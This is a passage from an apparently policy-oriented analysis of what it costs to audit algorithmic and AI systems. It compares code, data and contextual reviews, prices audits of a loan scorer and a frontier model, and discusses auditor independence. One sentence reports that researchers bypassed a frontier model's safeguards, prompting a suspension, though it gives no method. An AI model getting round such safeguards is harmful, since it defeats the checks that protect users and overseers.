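Suppose a regulator suspects that a programmer wrote a special rule for a friend. If the form records exact incomes, there are about 214 million possible applications. Submitting all of them at 100 a second would take 25 days, while an engineer could find the rule within minutes by reading the code, if the program is short. If the regulator instead suspects that the scorer refuses too many good borrowers under 25, reading the code would cost little but would not answer the question. The regulator would still have to pay for a study of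 real applicants.

The easier approach also varies across the chapter's own examples. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to calculate grades, and the results themselves revealed that it tended to favor children from private schools. Apple's updates limited battery performance on older iPhones. An outside tester would need phones of several ages to establish that pattern, while an engineer with the code could look for a condition that depends on the model or the battery.

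Code analysis can also become cheaper when it is repeated, as it did in the automated search for defeat devices. Testing the same firmware versions on the road would have required hundreds of cars.

The AI Act requires national authorities to exhaust tests and documents before they request source code. This order protects secrets, but it does not always minimize costs. An authority investigating biased outcomes may never need the code, while one investigating a hidden rule may have to pay for tests and document reviews that are unlikely to find it, and then for a code review as well.

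### AI tools and the price of a review

Large code reviews used to take months of expert work. NASA's study of Toyota's electronics took ten months and covered more than 280,000 lines of code, as well as hardware tests. The US Department of Transportation released it in February 2011.

AI tools now do much of the code reading. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP is open source, so the researchers could run a model on the code without asking permission. The developer of a private system would have to allow such a tool into its reading room.

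To estimate roughly how the price changes, assume a line of code is 10 tokens and having a strong model read a million tokens costs €10. One pass through 280,000 lines then costs €28, and 100 passes looking for different faults cost €2,800. If the model reports 400 suspected faults and an engineer needs half an hour to check each, the checking takes 25 days and costs €37,500 at €1,500 a day. The engineer's time would still account for over 90 percent of the total cost, so a tool with fewer false alarms would save much more than a cheaper one.

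Finding a flaw can also cause problems for others. After word of the PHP flaws leaked early, organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Attackers can use the same tools, so a regulator that demands code has to keep the list of suspected faults as secret as the code.

AI reduces the cost of data review less than that of code review. The corpus indexed for OLMo has 4.6 trillion tokens, more than a million times as many as the code in this example. Reading it once at the same price per token would cost €46 million. A small model at €0.10 per million tokens would reduce this to €460,000, but would probably miss more. Sampling would cost far less, but it helps only with common problems.

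Checking the model's findings is also harder in a data review. An engineer can often confirm a suspected coding fault by running the program with the right input. If a model flags a loan marked "defaulted" as possibly only late, someone has to find the payment history. Leading models are also poor at predicting which datasets will cause misbehavior. AI reduces the effort of reading in both kinds of review, but reading is a smaller part of the work in a data review.

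### What a leak would cost

CCIA supports its case for secrecy with allegations of Chinese theft from companies such as Motorola and Tesla. In the best-known Motorola case, an American jury found in 2020 that the Chinese company Hytera had misused trade secrets, including source code, that engineers took with them from Motorola. Tesla accused a former engineer of copying its driver-assistance code before joining a Chinese competitor. These cases show that code can be worth stealing, but the people alleged to have taken it were employees who changed jobs, not auditors. Regulators have seldom read code, so the lack of well-known leaks from them is only weak evidence that code would be safe with them.

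The Blavatnik School of Government brief expresses doubt that source code clauses in trade agreements reduce this risk. It says domestic trade-secret law may be more useful because a company can enforce it without its government's help. It favors dropping the clauses and adapting the trade-secret rules in those agreements. That would give a company a remedy against a rival or a careless auditor, but a lawsuit cannot make leaked code secret again.

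According to the brief, developers also fear damage to their reputation if an audit reveals poor performance or weak risk management. A regulator should not count this as a drawback of access in the same way as theft, because exposing such problems is one purpose of an audit.

Replacing code review with data review can increase the expected harm from leaks. Suppose each review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak. If the loan scorer's code is worth €200,000 to rivals, the expected loss from reviewing it is €200. If a leak of the 100,000 loan records did an average of €50 of harm to each borrower, the total would be €5 million, so the expected loss from reviewing the data is €5,000. For a frontier model, the code and weights might be worth €1 billion, which would make the expected loss from reviewing them €1 million. A reading room that cut the risk by 90% would be worth up to €900,000.

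### A loan scorer and a frontier model

The table below estimates the cost of a full audit of each system. The rate of €1,500 a day is the middle of the EU's range, though experts on frontier models probably charge more. The estimate of five staff for three months comes from The Future Society, and the figure of 4.6 trillion tokens comes from OLMo. The other workloads and prices are assumptions.

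| Cost | Loan scorer | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual audit | 10 days: €15,000 | 3,000 hours of attacks and other tests: €562,500 |
| Training data review | 6 days: €9,000 | 60 days, plus one reading by a small AI model: €550,000 |
| Code inspection | 2 days: €3,000 | 100 days: €150,000 |
| Preparation by the developer | 10 staff-days at €500: €5,000 | 5 staff for 3 months at €25,000 a month each: €375,000 |
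| Total, without delay or leaks | €32,000 | About €1.64 million |

With these numbers, leaving out the code saves about 9 percent in both cases. Code inspection would have to take about ten times as long to cost as much as everything else combined. That could happen at a bank whose scorer is hard to separate from decades of old software.

The smaller audit adds proportionally more to the cost of building the system. If the scorer cost €150,000 to build, its audit adds 21 percent. If the frontier model cost €500 million, its audit adds about 0.3 percent, which is within The Future Society's range. A regulator could reduce the burden on small developers by letting several banks share one audit of the same product, provided that each bank still tests it on its own applicants.

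Delay could cost more than anything in the table. If the new scorer would save the bank €20,000 a month in bad loans, a two-month wait for approval costs €40,000. A frontier developer could lose millions in sales from a delay of a few days. But a missed problem can cause delay too. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for more than two weeks after researchers bypassed its safeguards. Data review and code inspection can begin during development, but tests of the finished system have to wait until it is complete.

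### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the underlying accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. An auditor who needs a company's consent to see its training data is in a weak position to insist on access.

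Price competition can make this worse. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that firms that audit properly need protection from being undercut by those that don't. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both writers work in the industry, and stricter rules could bring business to Desai's firm, which sells accredited AI audits. Their concern is still reasonable, because a buyer who wants only a certificate has little reason to pay for a more thorough audit.

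The Digital Services Act shows the limits of rules on independence. Auditors may not accept fees that depend on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. But a company can still change auditors after a bad report. FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions in its first audit, including on subjects that the Commission was investigating, and X then replaced the firm, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons, but other auditors will have noticed that the change followed a bad report. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that auditors in the first round seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in depth.

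A regulator can make companies pay for oversight without letting them choose what it covers. The European Commission charged the largest platforms and search engines €54.8 million in 2025 to fund its supervision in 2026, and it decides what to investigate. Every company paid on time, although eleven court cases over the fees are under way. AI regulators could use a similar levy to hire auditors and could decide what those auditors examine, including whether they read the code.

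Finding qualified people might then be harder than finding money. According to Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Illinois has ordered audits by a profession that does not yet exist. The Commission recruited 80 people for its work on platforms in 2025, but later than planned, and the delay helped leave €15.7 million of its supervision budget unspent.
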